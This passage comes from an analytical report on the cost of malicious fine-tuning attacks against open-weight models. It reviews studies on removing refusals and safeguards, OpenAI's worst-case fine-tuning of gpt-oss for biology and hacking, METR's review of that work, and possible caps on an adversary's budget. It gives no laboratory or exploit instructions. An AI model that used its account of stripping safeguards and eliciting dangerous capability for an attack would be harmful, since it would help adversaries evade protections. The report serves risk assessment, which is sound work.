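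Small differences in this ranking mean little. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and the third, fourth and fifth models scored 0.321, 0.320 and 0.316. The best of the three safeguards tested beat the unprotected model by just 0.005, and the unprotected model was a slightly newer version of Llama 3 than the protected one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that some models got worse and then temporarily recovered during the attack, which is a good reason to test at intermediate points, though with so few questions some of the recoveries may be noise. Dahlgren and Muhamed's average is useful for ranking safeguards, but an assessor needs to know how many steps it takes a model to cross a threshold, and two models with the same average can cross it at very different points.

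Tuning the attack's settings makes a large difference in these tests. *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack, with settings tuned for each combination of model and attack, and reports that current methods for protecting finished models largely fail. Similarly, Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose a safeguard often claim it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best survive only several hundred steps. Developers have less reason to search for the settings that defeat their own safeguard, so assessors should discount a developer's figure until someone else has tried to defeat it.

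In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fixed the level of knowledge and measured the budget needed to reach it, which is what assessors want from a budget curve. They filtered ordinary medical knowledge out of the training data and also actively suppressed it during the model's original training. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model with filtering alone to predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. This result is only a ratio, so the absolute cost could still be low. If restoring the filtered model cost an adversary $100, restoring the more strongly protected one would cost about $2,000, which most organized groups could easily afford. The model was also tiny by current standards, and predicting medical text is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

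### Why 10,000 steps don't predict 100,000

A safeguard that holds for 10,000 fine-tuning steps may fail at 20,000, or it may never fail. Suppose a model scores 33% after 1,000 steps and 34% after 10,000, with an uncertainty of 3 points on each score. The true curve might be flat, rising by 4 points with every tenfold increase in steps, or about to climb steeply, as the invented curve did after $34,000. The data fit all three shapes, so extrapolating to 100,000 steps means assuming one of them without evidence from the test. A curve that has flattened could help justify a budget cap, but only with further reasons to think that it will stay flat.

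The extra steps are also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that an adversary who can perform 100 steps almost certainly has the compute, code and skill to do more. An attack ten times as large as theirs would take about 340 GPU hours, or $1,200 at the same price.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data is more likely to be the obstacle. Their 10,000 steps made two passes over about 80,000 examples. An adversary could reach 100,000 steps by making 20 passes over the same examples, which requires only more computing but may teach the model little after the first few passes. Keeping to two passes would require 800,000 examples. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They also say that the relationship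 between the effort spent on such a dataset and what a model learns from it is poorly understood. A tenfold increase in budget could therefore mean another thousand dollars of computing or a data collection effort beyond most groups, and the tests so far cover neither.

### Steps, tokens, GPU hours and dollars

It is hard to place these results on one curve because the researchers counted different things.

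| Study | Unit of the budget | Budget tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPU hours and dollars | 8 H100 hours, under $36 | Over 40% above a baseline of 58% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Steps and tokens | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Filtering withstood over ten times as much as earlier safeguards |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Steps | 500 steps of 8 examples | Scores from 0.145 to 0.358 |
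| Glarou and Jaggi | Tokens needed to reach a fixed level | Over 20 times the amount for filtering alone | Matched an unfiltered model's prediction of medical text |

Steps are the least informative unit, because the work in a step depends on the batch size and the length of the examples:

tokens processed ≤ steps × examples per step × tokens per example

Dahlgren and Muhamed used 500 steps, 8 examples per step and up to 2,048 tokens per example, or at most 8.2 million tokens. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues had 20 times as many steps but about 37 times as many tokens. Comparing steps can even make the smaller of two attacks look larger. Among the ten earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues list, the one by Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000 steps with one example each, or about 3,000 examples. The one by Tamirisa and colleagues used only 500 steps but up to 128 examples in each,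 or as many as 64,000 examples. The first test therefore had six times as many steps as the second but processed about one-twentieth as many examples.

Tokens are a better measure, but a larger model takes more compute to process the same number of them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens would take roughly ten times the 34 GPU hours that the 6.9-billion-parameter model took. GPU hours account for model size. Converting steps to dollars requires the batch size, example length, model size, chip and chip price, and researchers don't always publish all of these. For example, O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues described extensive fine-tuning of gpt-oss without giving the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

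Expert labour is missing from all four rows of the table. Wei and colleagues excluded it by design, and the others used existing collections of text, so the cost of creating the data doesn't appear in their budgets. Expert labour accounted for $30,000 of the $34,000 medium budget in the earlier example. An assessor can use these studies to estimate how much capability GPU hours add when suitable data already exists, but would have to pay experts and run new tests to learn how capability rises with expert hours.

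## A seven-figure test: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and use it to estimate the worst an adversary could do with the weights. Eric Wallace, who led the work, described it as "a first of its kind safety analysis", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The work is also the fullest published example of a test with a stated budget. Wallace and colleagues give the budget as a sum of money for computing and are much vaguer about data, expert labour and time.

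### The assumed adversary

The adversary in this test has technical expertise, good knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for RL. It can collect data on harmful capabilities and has a large computing budget; Wallace and colleagues give seven figures in US dollars as an example. It can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it can do a lot of further training on an existing one.

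A seven-figure budget runs from $1 million to just under $10 million. At the October 2026 price of $3.53 per GPU hour, that buys between 283,000 and 2.8 million GPU hours, about 5 to 47 times as many as the large budget in the earlier example. Zhang's taxonomy would put an adversary with this budget in the same financial band as the ransomware gang Conti. RAND's category for criminal groups stops at $1 million, so this adversary has more money than those groups, and its budget overlaps with those of many state-sponsored groups.

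The top of the range is hard to reconcile with the assumption about training from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model's original training run took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost about $7.4 million at the same price. An adversary with $9 million could afford that run, so only a lack of expertise, data or money for failed experiments would stop it.

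The table compares the stated adversary with what OpenAI reports about its own test.

| Budget component | Assumed adversary | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or tasks | Can collect relevant data; no quantity | 264 hacking challenges; no total for biology |
| Expert labour | Technical expertise; no hours | Some data built with biosecurity experts; no hours |
| GPU hours | Seven figures in US dollars | No figure |
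| Training runs | No figure | No figure |
| Staff and calendar time | No figure | No figure |

The most important omission is the number of GPU hours that OpenAI used. The seven-figure budget is the one assumed for the adversary, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI spent that much on the test or a small fraction of it. OpenAI reports that reviewers asked about the assumed resources and that it added clarifying language to the paper, but it left cost estimates for later.

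### Biology: a large gain from compliance and a small one from training

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold and treated a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached it. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as a reference point because a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below it would presumably also be below High.

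The researchers started with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and continued its training with RL. An initial stage removed nearly all refusals while preserving general ability. They then trained the model to use a web browser while answering biology questions, on a mixture of public data, internal data and machine-generated exercises. The exercises targeted debugging laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model had trailed human experts most in early experiments.

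Wallace and colleagues measured the result on four internal tests. An online summary of their paper lists the scores from the paper's charts, and the expert scores come from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Original gpt-oss | No refusals, with browsing | With biology training as well | o3 | Best other open model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% | about 20% |
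| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 68.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 26.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 23.0% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The expert column mixes measures. The 80% is the experts' most common answer, while 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI describes the 54% as a consensus score in the model card, but Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. The two documents also differ slightly on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point, but the model card shows o3 ahead.

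Almost all of the improvement came from steps that needed little specialist data. The score on the long-form questions rose from zero mainly because the model started to answer them, and browsing helped on tacit knowledge. The additional biology training, which required the expert data, added 4.6 points on the long-form questions and between 0.3 and 2.6 points on the other three tests. The whole procedure raised the ProtocolQA score by only 1.7 points.

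If each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions counts as an independent trial, a score of 28.2% has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the gain of 1.7 points could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 37%, below both the experts' 54% and the median expert's 42%. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model was worse than experts at this task, but we can learn very little from it about how much the fine-tuning budget improved the model's score.

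The evidence from TroubleshootingBench is weaker. Models and experts answered the same 52 questions, one for each protocol, so the same calculation gives an interval of about 14% to 38% around the model's 25.7%. That interval includes the experts' score of 36.4%, which comes from only 12 people. Because the questions were the same for both, the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests.

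The small gains have at least two possible explanations. OpenAI had already given the model extensive RL, so the model may have been close to the limit of what training could bring out. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than a dramatic change. Alternatively, the training data may have been too limited to teach the skill. Testing several budgets could help separate these explanations, but the researchers tested only one. They plotted the model's scores against training steps, which they did not convert to GPU hours or dollars.

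OpenAI also tried using more compute when the model answers, by having several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the scores. But voting can only help when the right answer is already the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 10% of the time, voting will discard it, while an adversary who can check answers would eventually find it. The result applies best to people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, which includes many novices.

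SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On SecureBio's virology test, however, the score fell from 42.2% with refusals removed to 38.2% after browsing training and 36.4% after biology training, according to the online summary. The test had 101 questions, so the fall may be noise. If the fall is real, an adversary interested in virology would use the version with only refusals removed, and the worst-case score is 42.2%.

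### Hacking: 264 challenges and a zero

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of hidden-text exercise that Wei and colleagues used. They divided public challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels, with some left unsorted. They saved the professional challenges for the final test and trained the model on the other 264. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to help decide when to stop training.

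The model worked at a command line with standard security tools installed and could browse the web. Because solutions to many public challenges are online, the researchers blocked the sites that contained them and any page with a challenge's answer or distinctive name. They did not observe the model cheating.

Training improved the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. In the model card, OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points behind o3. The intervals are probably too narrow. Wallace and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals but calculate them from the 5th and 95th percentiles of their resampled scores, which gives 90% intervals. They also resample the model's attempts but not the challenges, a weakness shared by the intervals of Wei and colleagues.

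The team then tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are emulated computer networks where an attacker must carry out a sequence of steps. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. All the models scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received a rough plan of the attack, but OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The results in the two documents come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

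A score of zero doesn't rule out a small chance of success. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. A model that succeeded on 5% of its attempts would fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time, and an adversary who could make hundreds of attempts would almost certainly succeed with it. But the models failed on all five networks, four of which were supposed to be easy, so a general inability to carry out long attacks seems more likely than bad luck.

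The failures the researchers describe fit that explanation. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. These are weaknesses in carrying out long tasks of any kind, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks. Compliance training added nothing, because the original model never refused a hacking task. Browsing rarely helped either. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something that advanced the task in 4%.

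Supervised fine-tuning did no better. The researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an internal precursor of o3. They also tried having gpt-oss reword those attempts first, so that they would be closer to its own style. Neither version led to improvement. Another method, in which the model proposed several next steps and chose one, produced only a minor gain. None of the additional methods gained more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

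### How many attempts would be enough

An adversary can also repeat each attack until it works. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using a variant of the usual pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

As before, p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The new term, α, is 1 when attempts are independent and smaller when the model tends to repeat its mistakes, in which case extra attempts help less. The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts.

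Invented values show how much α matters. If p is 7% and α is 0.5, the model solves 22% of challenges within 12 attempts and needs about 367 attempts to solve 75%. With the same p and independent attempts, it would need only 20. An assessor who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the computing the adversary needs by a factor of about 18.

The estimate is also a long extrapolation. OpenAI describes running 16 attempts per challenge, and if the fit relied on those, 367 attempts is about 23 times as many as the data covers. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge. If it can never solve 30% of them, no number of attempts will raise its score to 75%.

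Taken at face value, 367 attempts are well within the assumed adversary's budget. At the earlier example's $3 per attempt, they cost about $1,100 per target, so $1 million would pay for about 900 targets. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker may be able to make this many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for weaknesses. They think the number of attempts would probably deter anyone who wants to avoid notice on live systems. That seems right, but for the targets that Wei and colleagues class as resettable, the score after hundreds of attempts is a better measure of the danger than the score after 12.

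The hacking test also assumed a large computing budget but used very little data. At the earlier price of $50 per example, its 264 challenges would cost $13,200. Hacking challenges take longer to write than most examples, but even at $500 each they would cost $132,000. An adversary who could spend $1 million or more on GPUs could probably afford to commission many more challenges, including some that resemble its targets. The researchers' collection covered cryptography well but had no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

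### Comparison with other open models

Developers can't recall released weights, so Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier OpenAI releases. They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

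OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them a browser in its internal biology tests, and it acknowledges that this underestimates what an adversary could do with them. The omission makes the conclusion about marginal risk more cautious, because the same treatment would presumably have raised the rivals' scores and shrunk gpt-oss's apparent lead.

Nobody learned how dangerous the rival models could become, so the finding that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available doesn't establish that the absolute risk is low. Wallace and colleagues also recognize that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring capabilities to the High threshold without any one of them looking like a major step. If each new model scores three points higher than the best before it, five releases add 15 points, which is more than the gap between o3 and the fine-tuned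 gpt-oss on ProtocolQA.

TroubleshootingBench is the exception to the general pattern, because both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open models. Its questions come from procedures that experts have used in their own laboratories and that can't be found online, so it may be a better test of practical help than tests of published knowledge are. The original gpt-oss scored 23.0%, against 18.4% for the best of the other open models. Fine-tuning added less than three points, so an adversary would have gained most of the advantage without spending anything on training.

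In the 2025 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract for the 2026 conference version, they write instead that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release is limited. Readers can assess this later claim about risk from the evidence, whereas OpenAI also considered safeguards and threat models when it decided to release the model.

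### Whether the result is an upper bound

A novice could not have done this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and they say this helps them estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. The reasoning is sound if novices must train the model themselves, and the margin is then very large, since Zhang's lowest financial band ends at $1,000. The margin is smaller if a well-funded group trains the model and publishes it for novices to download. A seven-figure budget is then a realistic choice for a novice threshold, and only a group with more resources than OpenAI's team had would exceed the bound.

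In some respects, few groups would have been better equipped than OpenAI. It used the RL software it uses for its own reasoning models, and its engineers knew how gpt-oss had been trained. They also had internal biology data and browsing data from Deep Research, the company's research assistant. An outside team with several million dollars would have to build or find substitutes for all of this, and would probably waste more GPU hours. The result may therefore overstate what the assumed adversary could achieve with the same amount of computing.

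OpenAI's advantage is least certain in data. The first reason the researchers give for thinking their result may be too low is that their training sets were small and uneven. A state laboratory or a large biotechnology company could have years of experimental records and staff who can write new problems every day, so it could produce better training material than OpenAI even with less computing power.

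They also acknowledge that their tools were simple. The model had a browser or a command line, but no software for dividing a task among several copies of itself, which earlier studies had found useful. Adding such software takes engineering time but very few GPU hours, so an adversary with a much smaller budget might have scored higher by spending it differently. This is a reason to doubt that the largest computing budget always gives the worst case.

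The third reason concerns knowledge that gpt-oss may never have learned. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues think that restoring the removed documents might improve the model more than additional RL would. To see how much the reduction mattered, they gave the same compliance training to gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability and no such reduction. The two performed similarly on biology, which they think suggests that an adversary might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The evidence is indirect because the models may differ in other ways, and nobody restored the documents to gpt-oss and tested it again.

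The tests also measured the quality of the model's answers, not whether novices could use them. Most were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, each covering one step that could hold up an attacker. A model could improve on all of them without enabling a novice to complete the whole sequence. It could also help in ways that none of the tests covered, such as by keeping a discouraged beginner working. Seven figures of computing is an upper limit on only one input to an estimate of novice uplift, so the experiment cannot show that its result is an upper bound on that uplift.

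OpenAI did no domain-specific fine-tuning for the third category in its framework, AI self-improvement. The researchers judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that category and that modest further training was unlikely to change that. This is reasonable for a distant threshold, but it in effect assumes an adversary who spends nothing on fine-tuning beyond removing refusals.

### METR's review

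OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR. METR (2025) published an account of its review in October. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, and at OpenAI's request METR removed a comparison between the final paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, descriptions of the training data, and results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini. They had no results for gpt-oss because OpenAI ran those experiments later, taking their advice into account. METR therefore reviewed the plan for the gpt-oss experiments. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

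OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could implement within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Five experts working full time for those 14 days would have 560 hours, enough for about 1,100 examples at half an hour each. An adversary who could wait six months would have about nine times as many working days. A recommendation to build a large expert dataset would have been out of scope even if it was the best way to approximate the assumed adversary.

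METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. The three most relevant to the fine-tuning budget were in this group:

- Explain what computing, machine-learning expertise and data a low-resource actor would have.
- Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA. METR considered this test especially important because o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using.
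- Show how scores change as the model gets more computing at test time.

METR counts all three as implemented. OpenAI added the exercises in finding errors in protocols and published the plots. On the assumed actor, METR refers to the paper's description of a technically skilled adversary with seven figures to spend on GPUs. But the paper has no comparable description of a low-resource actor. Readers can infer that such an actor would achieve less, but not how much less, which is what the request was meant to find out.

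The other urgent recommendations concerned a flawed version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, the separation of refusals from genuine failures, and the criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replaced the flawed version and reported scores with refusals removed. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considers the recommendation on criteria only partly addressed.

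OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its reviewers and acted on 11. It rejected three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One of these, which affects the budget for running the model, was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and choose the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating all the tests. The small effects in its hacking experiments support that expectation for hacking. For biology, the published evidence is about voting, a different method that may have different results.

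METR also mentions a scenario that OpenAI had excluded from the review. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then use or train further. The start-up might have more resources and much better biological data than the assumed adversary, in which case OpenAI's result would not be an upper bound.

METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert scores it has to exceed. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR hopes that OpenAI will open these thresholds to outside scrutiny. It suggests that a developer could share its thresholds with the public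 or external reviewers before each evaluation that uses them, so that it could update them when new tests appear.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored far below the experts on ProtocolQA, so the missing criteria may have made no difference. They would matter for a model that scored 50% after fine-tuning, just under the experts' 54%. Even someone who accepted the seven-figure budget and every score couldn't tell whether that model had passed, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged gpt-oss holistically, in a way outsiders can't reproduce.

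## Where an upper limit on the budget can come from

Wallace and colleagues assumed that their adversary could spend seven figures on computing. The closest they come to justifying that limit is to assume that the adversary can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Without a better reason for the limit, a critic can always ask for a test with ten times the budget, and a developer can always reply that the original budget was large enough. To settle this dispute, an assessor needs a budget cap, the largest fine-tuning budget that an assessment has reason to consider.

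There are at least six possible grounds for a cap. Three of them combine into a usable rule: what the adversary can spend, what training a comparable model would cost, and what the cheapest other route to the same capability would cost. The other three are a flattened budget curve, a fraction of the original training compute, and the expected arrival of a better open model. These are weaker, mostly because they don't measure what an adversary would do.

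### What the adversary can spend

One upper limit on the budget is the money the adversary can raise, minus what it needs for premises, equipment and materials. If the assessor has described the adversary correctly, no test needs a larger budget than that. Before the deduction, Zhang's financial bands give caps of $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, but no cap for the highest band, which has no upper end.

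The reasoning is sound, but assessors can badly misdescribe the adversary. If a well-funded group might fine-tune the model and publish it, the cap has to reflect that group's money, even when the threshold concerns novices. Cash is also an incomplete measure. A student with $1,000 in savings might be able to use eight GPUs in a university cluster for four months, or about 23,000 GPU hours. Renting them would cost about $81,000 at $3.53 an hour, so an assessor who counted only the student's savings would set the cap about 80 times too low. The same problem arises with an employee who borrows a company's GPUs or a criminal who uses hijacked cloud accounts. Assessors should price everything the adversary can use, whoever pays for it.

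### Training a comparable model from scratch

Releasing a model would add little for an adversary who can afford to train a comparable one, so the assessor could ignore budgets larger than the cost of that training.

The resulting number depends heavily on the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost about $7.4 million at $3.53 an hour. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours, so training it would cost somewhat more than $740,000, which a criminal group with $1 million could just about afford. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million and the main training run of a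 frontier model above $10 million. The cost of training gpt-oss-120b falls within Zhang's fine-tuning range, so price doesn't clearly separate fine-tuning from training a model.

All of these figures cover only computing. A team that starts from scratch also has to collect the data and pay for engineers and failed runs, so its total cost is higher. But the price of the same run should fall as chips and training methods improve. At half the current GPU price, the gpt-oss-120b run would cost $3.7 million.

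There is a more basic problem with the argument. A model that the adversary trains from scratch would need the same dangerous fine-tuning as the released one. If S is the cost of the original training and b is the fine-tuning budget, an adversary who starts from scratch pays S + b, and one who downloads the model pays only b. The release therefore saves this share of the total:

share saved = S / (S + b)

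For an adversary with a fine-tuning budget of $400,000, the release of gpt-oss-120b saves 95% of the total cost of training and fine-tuning. The saving is still half at a budget of $7.4 million, which equals the cost of the original training, and falls to 10% only at about $67 million. Because the release still saves money at budgets above the training cost, that cost is better understood as a conventional limit, above which the release saves less than half of the total. An assessor who thinks a smaller saving still matters could use a multiple of the training cost.

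### The cheapest other route

An adversary wants a result and has no reason to prefer one model over another. If another route reaches the same capability for $150,000, a rational adversary would not spend $300,000 fine-tuning the new model. The cost of the cheapest alternative therefore caps the budget. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the underlying point that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

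The most obvious alternative to the new model is another open-weight model. In the careful measurement of the invented example, the new model reached the 60% threshold at about $91,000. The release would save an adversary about $59,000 if an existing model reached the threshold at $150,000, but nothing if the existing model reached it at $60,000.

To find these figures, the assessor has to fine-tune the existing models as carefully as the new one. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss, and few others seem to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most current evaluations don't measure models systematically against such baselines. An assessor who tests existing models only as released will overestimate the cost of using them instead, and so set the cap too high.

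The limit is harder to set when the alternative to fine-tuning is a closed model. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests as an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could get from a closed model, either by jailbreaking it (using prompts that get around its safeguards) or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If a jailbreak gave full access to a stronger model, the cheapest alternative to fine-tuning gpt-oss would cost little more than a subscription, and the cap on the budget would be close to zero. But the provider can fix the weakness or close the account, while a downloaded model keeps working. Access that could end next week is therefore a poor basis for the irreversible decision to release a model's weights.

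Adversaries could also hire people. At $100 an hour, $150,000 buys 1,500 hours of a specialist's time, and in OpenAI's tests skilled experts found errors in laboratory protocols more reliably than any of the models. A state weapons programme can employ such people openly, but a terrorist cell usually can't and might be caught trying. The upper limit should therefore be based on the cheapest alternative available to the particular adversary.

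Equal test scores don't make two models equally useful. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run and in how often they fabricate answers. An assessor who compares only the budgets needed to reach the same score will miss some of these differences. Running costs are easy to add, but measuring how fabricated answers affect a novice who can't recognize them would require an uplift trial.

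### A budget curve that has flattened

In the invented example, raising the budget from $120,000 to $420,000 added only two points, from 62% to 64%. An assessor might reason that the curve has levelled off and will stay level, so budgets above $420,000 aren't worth testing. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the assessor to know anything about the adversary.

Measurement error is one difficulty. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, their difference has a standard error of about 4.2, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10. The assessor would need many more test questions or several more budget levels before calling the curve flat.

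Even a precisely measured curve describes only the method that produced it. If C_m(b) is the capability that method m reaches with budget b, the adversary's capability is the highest value over all the methods available:

C(b) = max over m of C_m(b)

A flat curve for one method is a lower limit on C(b). Casper and colleagues list many other ways of modifying a model, including merging it with another model, removing some of its parameters and altering its internal activity. They point out that safety measures that resist some of these can fail against others.

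Continued pre-training resumes the original kind of training on a large body of new text. OpenAI didn't try it on gpt-oss, although its researchers thought it might help more than further RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports using about 35,000 H200 hours for continued pre-training, 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for RL on a model for Indian languages. At the H100 price, which is somewhat low for an H200, the continued pre-training cost about $124,000. That figure excludes finding and processing the documents, as well as discarded runs and retries. Still, a group with a few hundred thousand dollars could consider this method once further RL stopped improving its results.

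New methods also keep appearing. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often combined techniques or improved on earlier versions, and that some techniques only started to work once models were large enough. A flattened curve is a good reason to stop spending on one method and try another. If several quite different methods level off at a similar score, the case for a cap is stronger, but only for the methods that exist at the time.

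### A fraction of the original training compute

Assessors could also express the cap as a percentage of the compute used to train the model. They could then apply the same percentage to any model without studying adversaries. Possible percentages come from research on how much compute it takes to improve a model and from laws on who is responsible for a modified model.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve the model as much. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

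The evidence doesn't support assuming that an adversary will have got most of the available improvement by the time it has spent 1%. "Typically" leaves out the expensive cases, and the costs in the review run from about 0.001% to about 10%. The 10% case, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. The researchers also found that techniques with larger gains tended to cost more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if improvement stopped at 1%.

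The review has other weaknesses as a source for a cap. It counts the cost of computing but not of human labour, which can be most of a fine-tuning budget. Its figures come from other teams' papers rather than new experiments, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in each individual estimate. Because many people can afford these techniques, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers act at capability levels below those they consider dangerous.

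All the training listed for the Indian-language model adds up to about 53,000 GPU hours. If the starting model had taken as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b, this would be about 2.5% of that compute, even without counting the experiments. An ordinary developer can evidently exceed 1% for ordinary commercial or national purposes.

The legal figures are much higher. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and European Commission (2025) guidelines explain when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

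California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar provision. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's training compute, according to thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

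The table applies the percentages to gpt-oss-120b.

| Fraction of training compute | Origin | H100 hours | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Cheapest technique in the review | 21 | $74 |
| 1% | Usual upper end in the review | 21,000 | $74,000 |
| 10% | Most expensive techniques in the review | 210,000 | $741,000 |
| One quarter | Earlier draft of SB 1047 | 525,000 | $1.9 million |
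| One third | EU guidelines | 700,000 | $2.5 million |

The final SB 1047 figure, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, doesn't fit in the table because it is a fixed amount. Assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that many operations would take about 21 million GPU hours and cost about $74 million, ten times the cost of the whole gpt-oss-120b training run.

A developer could try to use the EU figure to justify stopping its own tests at a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission gives the modifier the duty to assess the systemic risk from modifications of this size, because it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change that risk.

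But the rule is meant to decide who has to do the paperwork and risk assessment. This works for a company that fine-tunes a model and wants to sell the result in Europe. A criminal group that crosses the threshold also legally becomes a provider, but it will not assess the risk or notify the Commission, so nobody will have tested what its model can do. The Commission also does not claim that modifications below the threshold are harmless. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's capabilities with datasets that were not particularly large.

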